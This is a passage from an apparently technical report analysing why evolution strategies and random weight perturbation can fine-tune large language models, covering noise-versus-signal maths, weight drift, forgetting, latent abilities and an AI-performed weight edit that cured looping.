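The step size α sets how far the parent moves. Suppose four copies score 58, 60, 60 and 62. Their z-scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the update moves the weights towards the fourth perturbation and away from the first (own calculation). The update does not use the parent's own score.

Before 2025, researchers had used ES on networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more copies per update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion weights using 30 copies per update. Their program regenerated each perturbation from its random seed, one layer at a time, so training needed little more memory than running the model. The table gives their accuracy percentages on Countdown.

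| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

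ES used the same settings for every model, while PPO and GRPO each got a separate search for good settings. Even so, a later study did not reproduce ES's large lead over GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on two small models and four tasks. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, though it is still remarkable that ES usually came within a few points. For the smallest Llama model on Countdown, they measured 15.2% for ES, close to the earlier 16.8%, but 37.6% for GRPO, compared with 13.0% before. At least in that case, the disagreement is about how well GRPO works.

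### Signal and noise

Classical bounds on search without gradients suggest that the number of trials should grow with the number of weights, and a simple calculation by Dailey and colleagues explains why.

Suppose the reward near the parent is a straight slope, and let g be its gradient, which here points towards higher reward. Each perturbation splits into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it:

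εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥

Here ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and uᵢ is a standard normal number. Only the first part changes the reward, so copy i scores σ‖g‖uᵢ more than the parent, and its z-score is about uᵢ. The update becomes

Δθ ≈ (α/N) Σ uᵢ²ĝ + (α/N) Σ uᵢεᵢ⊥

The first sum is the signal, and it always points uphill because a copy that moved downhill gets a negative z-score, which reverses its direction. Since uᵢ² averages 1, the signal has an average length of α, regardless of the number of copies or weights.

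The second sum is noise. Each of its N terms has an average squared length of d − 1, and the terms point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to N(d − 1). Multiplying by (α/N)² and taking the square root gives a typical length of

α√((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as long as the signal.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive the matching result for a single m × n weight matrix. When the reward changes linearly with the weights, the average squared error of the estimated gradient is (mn + 1)/N times the gradient's squared length. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 30 perturbations, the error is typically about 750 times as long as the gradient (own calculation). They also studied perturbations made by multiplying one random column by one random row, which need only 8,192 random numbers for a matrix of that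 size instead of 16.8 million. This raises the average squared error by 0.098%. They used such perturbations to train models with up to 14 billion weights.

ES therefore does not estimate the gradient accurately. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" in large language models because nearly all of each update is at right angles to the useful direction, and it argues for searching a much smaller space. The paper is right about the updates, but its conclusion follows only if the sideways movement does enough harm to cancel the gain from movement in the useful direction.

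### The cost of moving sideways

An ES update moves each weight by random noise with a standard deviation of about α/√N. By the quadratic expansion, this noise costs ½(α²/N)Tr(H) on average, where H is the Hessian of the loss and the reward is the loss with its sign reversed. The expected gain from an update is therefore about

α‖g‖ − (α²/2N) Tr(H)

The number of weights matters only through the trace. If α has its best value, N‖g‖/Tr(H), the gain is N‖g‖²/(2Tr(H)). A step along the exact gradient can guarantee ‖g‖²/(2λ), where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. When N is much smaller than Tr(H)/λ, an ES update achieves roughly this fraction of the guaranteed gain:

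Nλ/Tr(H)

The ratio Tr(H)/λ is called the effective rank. If all 7 billion directions curved equally, it would be 7 billion, and 30 copies would achieve about four billionths of the gradient's gain. They would achieve a tenth of that gain if 300 directions shared all the curvature equally, which would make the effective rank 300. These figures are this report's own calculation and ignore jitter in the scores.

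The classical bounds describe the worst case, and random search can do better when the effective dimension is low. If most directions are flat, errors in them barely change the loss.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that the rate of progress can depend on the effective rank instead of the number of weights. Their method, MeZO, tests one random direction per step by moving the weights both ways along it. On a model with 13 billion weights, it beat gradient-based fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks. It used a twelfth of the memory but took 20,000 steps instead of 625. It worked only when a prompt presented the task as ordinary text, which the researchers suggest keeps the task close to what the model learned in pretraining.

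The effective rank can be small even if the other directions are not exactly flat. In an example from *DPZero* (2023), the second-largest curvature is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on. Every direction is curved, but the effective rank grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, it is about 23 (own calculation).

These theories assume a low effective rank. Nobody has measured it reliably in a large language model, because that requires the trace.

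### Indirect evidence for a few curved directions

Liang and colleagues looked for signs of low-dimensional curvature in how models respond to noise. They made 240 perturbed copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and tested them on GSM8K maths problems, school science questions and identifying what pronouns refer to. They calculated the average gain from picking the best of N copies. At σ = 0.0003, the gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, with no sign that larger models needed more.

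This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 above and the best of 100 is 2.5 above (own calculations). The gains from extra draws shrink in this way whether the underlying space has ten dimensions or ten billion. The researchers accept that this pattern is generic and stress that it does not shift with model size, but a bell curve predicts that too. They also measured each gain on the same questions they used to pick the best copy, so part of each gain is due to luck in the selection. The experiment does establish that small random steps keep producing higher scores on those questions as models grow.

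Their other clue is that the reward often rose, peaked and then fell in long training runs. They reproduced this with a simple quadratic model that has 16 sharp directions, with a curvature of 1, and 112 flat ones, with a curvature of 0.05. Each update multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − αλ in a direction with curvature λ, where α is the step size, and adds noise in every direction. With a step size of 0.1, the sharp directions cover 90% of the distance in about 22 updates, while the flat ones need about 460 (own calculation, with an invented step size). The gains from the sharp directions therefore arrive early, while noise keeps building up in the flat directions and eventually outweighs those gains.

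Larger populations reduce both the noise and the decline, in the simple model and in Liang and colleagues' ES runs. A few sharp directions are therefore enough to explain the pattern, though they note that other things, such as drift from one basin to another, could also contribute.

### Training a model through thirteen numbers

Researchers can measure how many dimensions a task needs more directly by restricting training to a few of them. They freeze the original weights, pick k random directions and train only how far to move along each one. The task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest k for which this works nearly as well as training every weight.

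Geometry explains how k can be small. In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. In d dimensions, a random k-dimensional slice can generally meet a set of solutions with at least d − k dimensions. A small intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that good solutions extend in almost every direction.

Chunyuan Li and others introduced this measurement for neural networks in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan and others applied it to fine-tuning language models in 2021. According to Liang and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension was surprisingly small and fell as models grew. *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites such work for the claim that fine-tuning can happen in 200 or fewer dimensions.

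Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower. They changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W stretches its inputs most. The small matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share.

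GRPO raised the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning by imitation has to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward carries little information beyond whether an answer was right. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match full training.

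The 15-point gain depends on how the starting model is scored. In another comparison in the same paper, with different training data and prompts, the starting model scores 88.2% and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% when GRPO trained every weight. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight (own calculation).

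One explanation the researchers offer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their experiments cover only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and the researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

These results are evidence that useful changes can be simple, but they don't show that random trials can find them. GRPO used gradients to choose the 13 numbers, and the directions those numbers controlled came from the trained weight matrices. ES uses neither, so it depends on whatever signal it can detect in the noise.

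### Better models from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues found that ES can improve the parent without finding better copies to move towards. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, using 800 problems, 30 copies per update, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Later in training, the parent kept improving even though almost every copy did worse than it did. The researchers call this the ES paradox, and also saw it in another language model and in an image classifier with 60,000 weights that they trained from scratch.

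All the perturbations have nearly the same length, so if the curvature comes from many directions, it lowers every copy's reward by about the same amount. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between the copies. If the parent scored 80 and the four copies from the earlier example scored 68, 70, 70 and 72 instead, their z-scores, and therefore the update, would be exactly the same as before.

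The update is also much shorter than the perturbations it combines. The table compares the two for the settings Dailey and colleagues used. The calculations are this report's own and ignore jitter and uneven curvature.

| | One perturbed copy | ES update |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the gradient | about 0.001, uphill or downhill | about 0.0005, uphill |
| Total length | 84 | 7.6 |
| Average damage from curvature, relative to a copy | 1 | 1/120 |

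For example, suppose curvature lowers each copy's score by 6 points and the slope makes the scores vary by about 1 point. Almost every copy will then score below the parent. But the update gains about 0.5 points from the slope and loses only 0.05 to curvature (own calculation with invented numbers).

This works only if the ranking of copies at a distance from the original model gives some information about the slope near it. Dailey and colleagues tested this by moving saved versions of the model along 300 random directions, at noise scales from 0.0001 to 0.002. Directions that scored relatively well at a small scale also tended to score relatively well at a large one, even when every large step lowered the score. The correlation weakened as the gap between the scales grew, but usually stayed positive.

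Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the parent, but training with them went more slowly. The reason is the fine jitter in the scores, which does not shrink with σ. If S is the total spread of the copies' rewards, the signal in the update is not α but

α · σ‖g‖/S

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slope makes scores vary by 1 point at σ = 0.001 and jitter adds another point. The signal is 71% of α (my calculation). At σ = 0.0001, the slope contributes 0.1 points against the same jitter, and the signal falls to 10% of α. Very large perturbations also weaken the signal, because the differences between copies then come mostly from uneven curvature.

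Combining the copies also matters. In another test, Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal ES update. The model improved, but less than with the full average, as the signal and noise calculation predicts. The best of 30 perturbations moves on average about 2.04σ along the gradient, and after shrinking, the signal is only 0.37α (own calculation, for a straight slope without jitter).

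The paradox also sets a minimum number of curved directions. In the quadratic model, the parent's average lead over its copies is at most √(r/2) times the spread of their rewards, where r is Tr(H)²/Tr(H²). This r can never exceed the number of curved directions, and it equals the effective rank, Tr(H)/λ, only if all those directions curve equally. In Sudoku, the lead grew to several times the spread. A lead of four times the spread would require r to be at least 32 (own calculation). So the curvature must come from at least dozens of directions, though the paradox is also consistent with billions.

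### Why about thirty copies are enough

Adding copies shrinks the noise in an update but leaves the average signal unchanged. Once the damage from the noise is small compared with the gain from the signal, more copies help little. Dailey and colleagues checked this on the Sudoku task by making 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at about 30 copies, while the updates kept getting shorter.

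The number of trials needed may fall as models grow. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. After 300 updates, using 16 randomly changed copies per update instead of 64 lowered the reward by 3.5 points in the model with 0.5 billion weights, by 0.5 points with 1.5 billion and by 0.3 points with 3 billion. But the larger models were already closer to a perfect score. As a share of the points still missing from a perfect score, the shortfalls were 7.5%, 3.3% and 3.1% (own calculation), so the shortfall shrank clearly from the smallest model to the middle one but hardly at all from the middle one to the largest.

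The number 30 isn't special, either. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) attributes the apparent need for it largely to the reward. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, two copies often get the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from. If their scores differ, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, whether the gap is one question or fifty. A reward based on the loss changes smoothly, and training with it can work with a single perturbation per update.

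### Similar accuracy from different weights

If nearly all of each ES update is noise, the weights should wander far from where they started. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how far they moved in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. They used four tasks, with 200 training examples each: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts). The table gives accuracy percentages after training on one task at a time.

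| Task | Original | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES and GRPO reach similar scores but change the weights very differently. After training on Countdown, ES had moved the model 87.28 units and GRPO had moved it 1.00. ES changed nearly every weight, while GRPO barely moved about 88% of them.

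A random walk explains the distance. Each update adds noise with a squared length of about α²d/N in a new direction, so after T updates the total distance is about

α√(Td/N)

Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The predictions in the table use d = 4 billion (own calculations).

| Updates so far | Predicted length | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
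|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula does not include the tasks, the rewards or what the model learned. Even if the signal always pointed the same way, it would cover at most about 0.075 units in the first 100 updates (own calculation). The large weight matrices followed the random walk closely, but this was not true of the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network and contain few weights.

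The ES and GRPO changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the two changes may have a small component in common. But ES moved the model less than 1% as far in GRPO's direction as GRPO did (own calculations). The two methods evidently do not need to make the same change to reach similar accuracy.

Hoy and colleagues also tested models at three points on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. Accuracy changed smoothly, and some of these models scored higher than both solutions. A region of poor performance between the solutions should have lowered the scores, although three points cannot rule out a narrow one. The result fits the idea that most of the distance between the solutions lies in directions that hardly affect the tasks.

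Ba and colleagues found that ES moved four other models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. They then reset the weights that had changed only slightly to their original values. Performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had undone most of the changes. They conclude that a small set of larger changes produces the gains.

However, the larger changes may not be special. In the smallest model, the 7.5% of changes above 0.0015 made up 41% of the total squared length. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest 7.5% would make up about 37% (own calculations). Most of the large changes could therefore be the tail of the random walk, with some of the signal mixed in.

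### When the drift does harm

Dailey and colleagues conclude that random drift can change a language model's weights dramatically without affecting its performance. That may hold for the task being trained, since its reward would fall if the drift did too much damage, but no reward protects the model's other abilities.

Hoy and colleagues tested those abilities after each of the four tasks. On MMLU, the general knowledge exam, the model's score fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. The drift helps explain the timing. After T updates, it amounts to random noise with a standard deviation of about α√(T/N) in each weight, so training can be compared with a single random perturbation (the noise scales are this report's own calculations).

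| Tasks trained | Equivalent noise scale | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 73.8 | 78.3 |

Chen and colleagues found that the general knowledge score of a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, stayed flat up to σ = 0.0015. The decline under ES therefore begins roughly where random noise alone might start to do damage. Moving the weights further in the ES direction also hurt other abilities about as much as moving them in a random direction.

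Drift cannot be the full explanation, because the model's score for following instructions rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. But ES also reduced performance on earlier tasks. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, Countdown accuracy was 37.4% after ES training on that task, then fell to 20.3% after training on the other three. Under GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 ES updates per task on the Qwen3 model, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply.

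Abdi and colleagues saw similar damage when training on a single task. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

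Ba and colleagues dispute that ES generally causes forgetting. They point out that Abdi and colleagues used one model, one training task and one test of older abilities, and suggest that the model overfitted its 200 training examples. They trained three models on the much larger GSM8K training set and tested them on five other tasks. The models' average single-answer accuracy on those tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points (own calculations), so there was little sign of broad damage. However, ES did not improve the largest model on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.0%.

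A small training set is unlikely to be the only cause, because GRPO trained on the same 200 examples in the experiments by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues without causing the same losses. The random-walk formula could reconcile the results, since the drift depends on the step size, the number of updates and the number of copies. Using four times as many copies would halve the drift, but each update would take four times as much computation. Stopping when the reward levels off takes no extra computation, and in the Countdown run it would have avoided the later losses on HellaSwag.

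## Why the effect appears only in competent models

Random weight changes mostly help models that are already fairly capable. Gan and Isola used RandOpt with 3,000 perturbed copies of each model and a vote among the best 50. On Countdown, RandOpt failed around untrained weights and with GPT-2, helped little at half a billion weights, and helped much more at about 1.5 billion. In still larger models, the unperturbed originals began to catch up, so RandOpt added less.

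Gan and Isola describe this pattern but do not establish its cause. It could come from the variety of the training data, from abilities that larger models have but do not show, or partly from the way researchers measure the effect.

### Competence at which task

The jump near 1.5 billion weights occurs mostly on Countdown. The table shows how many percentage points RandOpt added to the scores of three Qwen2.5 models in Gan and Isola's main experiments (own calculations from the reported scores).

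| Task | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 8.3 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 14.2 | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| MATH-500 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.6 | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| MBPP | 15.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| ROCStories | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| USPTO | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The smallest of the three models gained more than the largest on four of the seven tasks. Without added noise, the smallest model solved 39.9% of the GSM8K problems but only 0.1% of the Countdown puzzles. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether a model already has some competence at the task, which its size only roughly predicts.

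Models with similar sizes and starting scores can also improve by very different amounts. On Countdown, the base version of OLMo-3-7B went from 9.8% to 30.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.8% to 63.6%.

Solution density rises steadily with model size on both GSM8K and Countdown. But Gan and Isola measured it with stronger noise (σ = 0.005) than they used for RandOpt (0.001 to 0.003), and that difference is important.

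### Training on many kinds of data

Gan and Isola's best clue to the cause is their experiment with one-dimensional signals, in which a small network received the start of a straight line and predicted the rest by taking its own predictions as input. They tested an untrained network, one trained only on straight lines, and one trained on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, harmonic curves, S-shaped curves, sawtooth waves and square waves, each with random settings. For the main test, they made 1,000 perturbed copies of each network with σ = 0.002 and selected the five that followed the line best.

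| Training before the noise | Original network | Perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not follow the line | Draw nearly the same curve as the original |
| All six kinds of curve | Follows the line unreliably | Draw many different curves, a few close to the line |
| Straight lines only | Follows the line almost perfectly | Draw nearly the same line |

Gan and Isola call these the needle-in-a-haystack, thicket and plateau regimes. They also tested the untrained network with two standard ways of setting the starting weights, and raised σ until the copies drew visibly different curves. They still found no good continuations, so the failure was not simply due to too little noise.

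One simple explanation for the middle row is that a network averages the possible continuations when it cannot tell which curve it is seeing. In an invented example, the first few points fit both a line heading for 10 and a square wave about to drop to 0. If the two are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 5, which is wrong in both cases. The network has learned both continuations, so a small weight change that gives one of them more influence moves the prediction closer to 10 or to 0. This explanation does not apply to an untrained network, which has learned neither continuation, or to a network trained only on lines, which has learned only one.

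The selected copies also helped on curves that weren't used to select them. Gan and Isola chose copies using a set of curves of one type, averaged the copies' predictions, and tested the average on 256 new curves of that type. After mixed training, the average predicted them better than the original network did.

If variety is what matters in language models too, then a model trained on a narrow collection of text should have few task experts near its weights, even if it is large. Nobody appears to have tested this by training two language models of the same size on the same amount of text, one broad and one narrow. The closest evidence comes from Dailey and colleagues, who trained a model on a single task and found that random noise became consistently harmful as the model specialised. That looks like a move from the thicket to the plateau, but it would also happen if training simply continued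 until the reward had little slope left.

Variety in the training data can't by itself explain the differences between model sizes. The smallest Qwen2.5 model presumably learned from much the same broad mixture of text as the largest, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages. A small network may be unable to learn all the patterns in such a mixture well enough to have good alternatives to choose between. The signal experiment doesn't test this, because Gan and Isola changed the training data but not the network's size.

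### Starting points that adapt quickly

Gan and Isola also compare pretrained weights with the results of evolution. The Baldwin effect is the tendency of evolution to favour genes that let an animal quickly learn something useful. The biologist George Gaylord Simpson named it in 1953 after earlier work by James Baldwin.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a computer model of how learning can guide evolution in 1987. Each simulated organism has 20 switches, and only one combination of settings gives any benefit. Genes fix some of the switches and leave the rest to learning, which consists of up to 1,000 random guesses. An organism that has to guess all 20 switches has about a one in a million chance of success per guess. If its genes already fix 10 of them correctly, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and 1,000 guesses succeed about 62% of the time (own calculations). Organisms that succeed sooner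 have more offspring, so the correct genes spread.

The parallel with RandOpt is close. Random guessing fails from scratch but works after a slower process has come close to a solution.

The machine learning version is MAML, a method that Chelsea Finn and others introduced in 2017. It trains a network to be a good starting point for many tasks. If Lᵢ is the loss on task i, gᵢ its gradient and α the length of a learning step, MAML minimises the total loss after one step on each task:

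Σ Lᵢ(θ − αgᵢ) ≈ Σ Lᵢ(θ) − α Σ ‖gᵢ‖²

The approximation holds for small steps. Ordinary training on a mixture of tasks minimises only the first sum. The second sum favours weights where the individual task losses have steep slopes, so that a short step can lower them a lot. Steep slopes also help random search, since the typical gain from a random step is about σ‖gᵢ‖.

Gan and Isola conclude that pretraining implicitly finds a starting point like the ones MAML looks for. But evolution and MAML both select for performance after learning, while the usual pretraining loss does not reward being easy to adapt.

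Ordinary training can still reach the same weights as MAML. Suppose a model has one weight x and two tasks with losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². The average loss is lowest at x = 0, where each task has a loss of 1 and the slopes are −2 and 2. One gradient step with α = 0.25 moves x to 0.5 for the first task and to −0.5 for the second, which cuts each task's loss to 0.25. MAML would also lead to x = 0, because a step of this size divides each loss by four from any starting point (own calculations). The two methods give different results when the tasks have different curvatures, because MAML then puts less emphasis on tasks that a single step can mostly fix.

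So pretraining could produce an adaptable model even though it doesn't optimize for adaptability. However, the comparison doesn't explain why this would happen more in larger models. It would be stronger if someone showed that a model trained with MAML has more task experts nearby than an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

### Latent abilities

Perhaps a small random change can only bring out abilities that a model almost shows already. Gröger, Wen and Brbić develop this idea in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. Competent models have more of these abilities, so random changes should help them more often.

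To study what ordinary fine-tuning does inside a network, researchers trained LoRA adjustments for 18 models. They split the effect on each model's internal activity into a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies with the input. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the accuracy gain on 17 tasks. Keeping only the varying part preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved 84% and 75%. The constant part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but on these tasks it was often unnecessary.

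They then trained only the constant part. This "shift adapter", which matched LoRA's accuracy in the earlier comparison, has about 40,000 numbers for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. The adapter applies the same push for every question, so the frozen network must determine which answer each question gets.

A constant shift can store new information, so its success doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Two of the nine behaviours that Gröger and colleagues studied were arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which no model could have learned in pretraining. A trained shift worked as well as LoRA on both. The researchers therefore count an ability as latent only if the shift also works on inputs that it never saw in training. This test is sensible, but a shift towards the right answer format would also pass it.

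#### When the abilities form

The most useful evidence for the size question comes from testing a single model at different stages of training. Gröger and colleagues repeated their tests on 15 public checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-7B. At 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift already raised accuracy on three text classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On science questions, specialist subjects and sentence completion, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens. Pythia-12B acquired its abilities in the same order.

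Another test involved 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of them, while a constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. At that stage, training could teach the model something that a constant shift could not bring out. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41.

All these checkpoints have the same number of weights, so a model can lack an ability and later, without growing, acquire it in a form that a small push can release. If random weight noise works by releasing such abilities, it should start helping with each task at about the same point in training as the shift does. Gröger and colleagues did not publish a random search on these checkpoints, so this prediction is untested.

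#### How wide the useful states are

If random noise produces experts by pushing the network into a useful state, it should do so more often when a wider range of pushes works. Gröger and colleagues call this range the "actualizing region". The table gives its typical width for the nine behaviours.

| Change to the trained shift | Keeps at least 90% of the gain | Keeps at least half |
|---|---|---|
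| Length, relative to the trained shift | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.61 to 1.86 |
| Rotation away from its direction | up to 34° | up to 50° |

A tolerance of 50° is very strict in a space with thousands of dimensions. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model represents each token with 3,584 numbers, and the angle between two random directions in that space is almost always between 87° and 93° (own calculation). A push in a truly random direction would therefore practically never fall within 50° of the trained direction.

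The gain may instead depend on how far the push goes in the trained direction, with the sideways part doing little harm. Rotating a push by 50° without changing its length halves the gain and leaves 64% of the push in the original direction, close to the 61% at which a shortened push also keeps half the gain. Rotating it by 34° keeps nine tenths of the gain and leaves 83% in the original direction, close to the 80% a shortened push needs to keep as much (own calculations). The sideways part does more harm when it points towards another behaviour. For four behaviours that involved a consistent trait, rotating the push towards another trait's push removed half the gain at only 26°.

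Even on this reading, a push in a typical random direction would have to be about 37 times as long as the trained one to go far enough in the right direction (own calculation). Random weight noise can work this way only if the network turns it into pushes that favour useful directions, or if a much smaller push is enough to raise a score slightly. Both are plausible but unmeasured.

The random searches for these behaviours weakly support the idea. Among the eight models where the search found any experts, the rank correlation between width and the share of experts was 0.43. But width also correlated with how well a model performed the behaviour after the trained push (rank correlation 0.64). Wide regions could therefore be a side effect of competence rather than the reason random search succeeds.

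A LoRA experiment is also in some tension with the experiments on biased logits. LoRA kept 83% of its gain when Gröger and colleagues switched it on only while the model read the question, but 12% when they switched it on only for the answer. A logit bias acts only while the model writes, yet Dufour and colleagues found that it worked about as well as weight noise in votes on longer mathematical answers. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that has to give a short labelled answer does most of its computation while reading the question.

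### An edit that stopped a model from looping

In November 2026, MIT researchers Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a small weight change had released an ability. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%, without using gradient descent. The news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) gives the fullest results.

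| Measurement | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K score | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score for following instructions (IFEval) | 21% | 62.3% |

The original model kept repeating pieces of its reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra examined the model's answers to practice problems, traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of two layers, and corrected it. The share of MATH-500 answers that stayed under the limit rose by about 60 percentage points, and the score rose by about 40. If two thirds of the newly finished answers were right, finishing them would explain the whole gain (own calculations).

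Gemma 3 270M, a second model used as a check, rarely looped, and Astra found no edit that significantly improved its mathematics. The model's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra with no single cause to correct.

There is some doubt about how Astra did it. Ahmed notes that an edit like this might come from searching over weights rather than understanding them. He tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on reading the weights of small image classifiers and found that it relied partly on familiarity with well-known datasets. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra had probably learned from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. This doubt doesn't affect the point here, because the edited weights work however Astra found them.

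The model in this result had only 0.8 billion weights, but it had far more mathematical ability than its scores reflected, and a tiny edit released it. So even a small model can have much better weights nearby if one simple fault spoils most of its answers. If random noise also works by releasing abilities, it should help most when a model has such a fault, whatever its size, and least when the errors have many unrelated causes.

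Random noise might not have fixed the looping, because Astra chose the direction of its edit, while a random step moves the weights only about σ in any particular direction. Measuring how often randomly perturbed copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B stop looping would test this and take little compute.

### How measurement can create a threshold

Part of the apparent threshold may come from the tests themselves.

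#### The same noise for every size

Gan and Isola measured solution density with σ = 0.005 for every model, which could make a gradual change in curvature look sudden. In the earlier formula, the chance that a random step lowers the loss depends only on the ratio σTr(H)/‖g‖. Suppose there are five models of increasing size, and this ratio halves from each to the next. These ratios are invented, and the other figures are this report's own calculations.

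| Ratio at σ = 0.005 | Share of copies that improve, σ = 0.005 | Share that improve, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.003% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 16% | 42% |
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 48% |

A researcher who tested 500 copies of each model at σ = 0.005 would almost certainly find no improved copies of the smallest model, about 11 of the next and about 79 of the one after that. Useful changes would seem to appear at a certain size. With a fifth of the noise, a good share of the copies improve at every size, so there is no threshold. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, since it never predicts that more than half the copies improve, and Gan and Isola measured 64% in the largest model.

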